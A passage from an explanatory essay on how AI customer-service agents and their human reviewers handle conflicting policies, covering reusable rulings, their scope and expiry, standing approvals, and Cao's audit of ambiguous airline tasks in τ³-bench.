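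CHAP keeps its records in a log that participants can add to but not rewrite. This helps if a customer disputes a refusal a year later, but it could conflict with a customer's legal right to have personal data deleted. The CHAP paper advises storing sensitive material elsewhere and putting only a reference in the log. It also acknowledges that the protocol can't stop people from approving things they haven't read. The protocol is an early draft, and the paper lists testing it in real organizations as future work, so there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

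### Using one ruling for many cases

Applying a $10 ruling to 50 similar cases brings its cost down to 20 cents a case, but if the ruling is wrong, the agent will repeat the mistake 50 times. Suppose the agent will apply a supervisor's ruling to 50 burned lamps, the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, and each wrong decision costs $400. The expected cost is $10 + 0.1 × 50 × $400 = $2,010. Asking the head of operations, whose answer determines what is right, would be much cheaper even at $100. The agent should therefore consider how often it will reuse an answer before it chooses whom to ask.

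It also has to know what the answer covers. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, a reviewer rewrites an agent's reply and suggests a goodwill credit because the customer has been with the company for eight years and has had repeated problems. That isn't a ruling on what the refund policy means, and an agent that treated it as one would start giving credits to everybody. The retailer could record a reusable ruling like this:

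| Part of the ruling | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer | The $300 limit doesn't apply to goods destroyed by accident. |
| Reason | The limit is meant to stop customers from keeping goods after a refund. |
| Scope | Claims of up to $500 with a photo or an official report |
| Exclusions | Theft, loss in the mail and deliberate damage |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when either policy changes |
| Who may overturn it | The head of operations. Supervisors may suspend it and ask for a new ruling. |

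Knowing the reason for a ruling helps the agent with cases the ruling doesn't mention. If a customer's dog chewed a $350 rug but left most of it intact, the customer still has something to keep, so the reason may not apply. The agent should ask the reviewer about the rug instead of deciding that it counts as "destroyed".

AWS gives similar advice about standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a type of action once and the agent repeats it without asking. Each approval should cover a specific action or resource, and someone should be able to review and revoke it. Riskier approvals should need regular confirmation or not be available at all. AWS advises against approving all future actions of a given type, because that removes human oversight from them. For the same reason, the head of operations should answer "use your judgment on fire claims" only if they mean to delegate the decision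 to the agent instead of ruling on the $300 limit.

An expiry date keeps the retailer from applying a ruling after the reasons for it no longer hold. But the ruling should last long enough that the reviewer doesn't have to keep answering the same question. If fire claims arrive once a month and the ruling lasts only a month, each $10 ruling settles about one case.

If two people own the conflicting policies, both should agree to the ruling, or the company should decide in advance whose answer prevails. CHAP has an optional feature for joint decisions, with rules such as unanimous approval or a weighted vote with a veto. When someone overturns a ruling, the retailer should keep the old version and record which claims relied on it. If the old ruling was to refuse those claims, the retailer then has to decide whether to contact the customers it turned away.

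### Correcting the policy itself

Recorded rulings can pile up until the real policy is spread across dozens of notes. Something similar happened when the company Sierra revised the airline test that Cao had audited. The new version, *τ³-bench* (2026), changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao considered affected by ambiguity, but left the text of the airline's policy unchanged.

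Two of those tasks depend on whether a basic-economy passenger can upgrade and then change the flight. In one, Sierra told the simulated customer to ask for the upgrade and then the flight change, and the agent should do both. In the other, the customer must refuse any upgrade, and the agent should deny the flight change. Cao sees these as opposite answers under the same clause, and as strong evidence that the clause is ambiguous.

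An agent could follow both answers by allowing the upgrade only when the customer asks for it, and Sierra may have had that rule in mind. But the rule isn't in the policy, so an agent facing a new customer would have to guess it, as would anyone writing a new task.

Cao proposes adding one sentence to the policy, saying that agents should not suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction "unless the user explicitly requests it". This gives the intended answer in both tasks and would cover future ones. The airline might not like that only passengers who already know about the upgrade can use it to change their flights. But once the rule is in writing, the airline can see this drawback and decide whether to accept it.

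Sierra's changes to the tasks about delayed flights show how easily an unwritten interpretation gets lost. In the original answer key for one task, the passenger gets a $150 certificate. In the revised key, the passenger gets nothing because they don't want to change or cancel the booking. Cao suggests making the stricter reading explicit by requiring agents to complete a change or cancellation before offering compensation.

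In the lamp case, the head of operations could add a sentence to the fraud policy: "This limit does not apply to goods destroyed by accident if the customer provides a photo or an official report." Customers and new employees would then see the same rule as the agent. Before publishing the new wording, the retailer should use it to run its agent on past claims, including thefts and partly damaged goods, to check that it hasn't created another conflict. The retailer can then retire the separate ruling.
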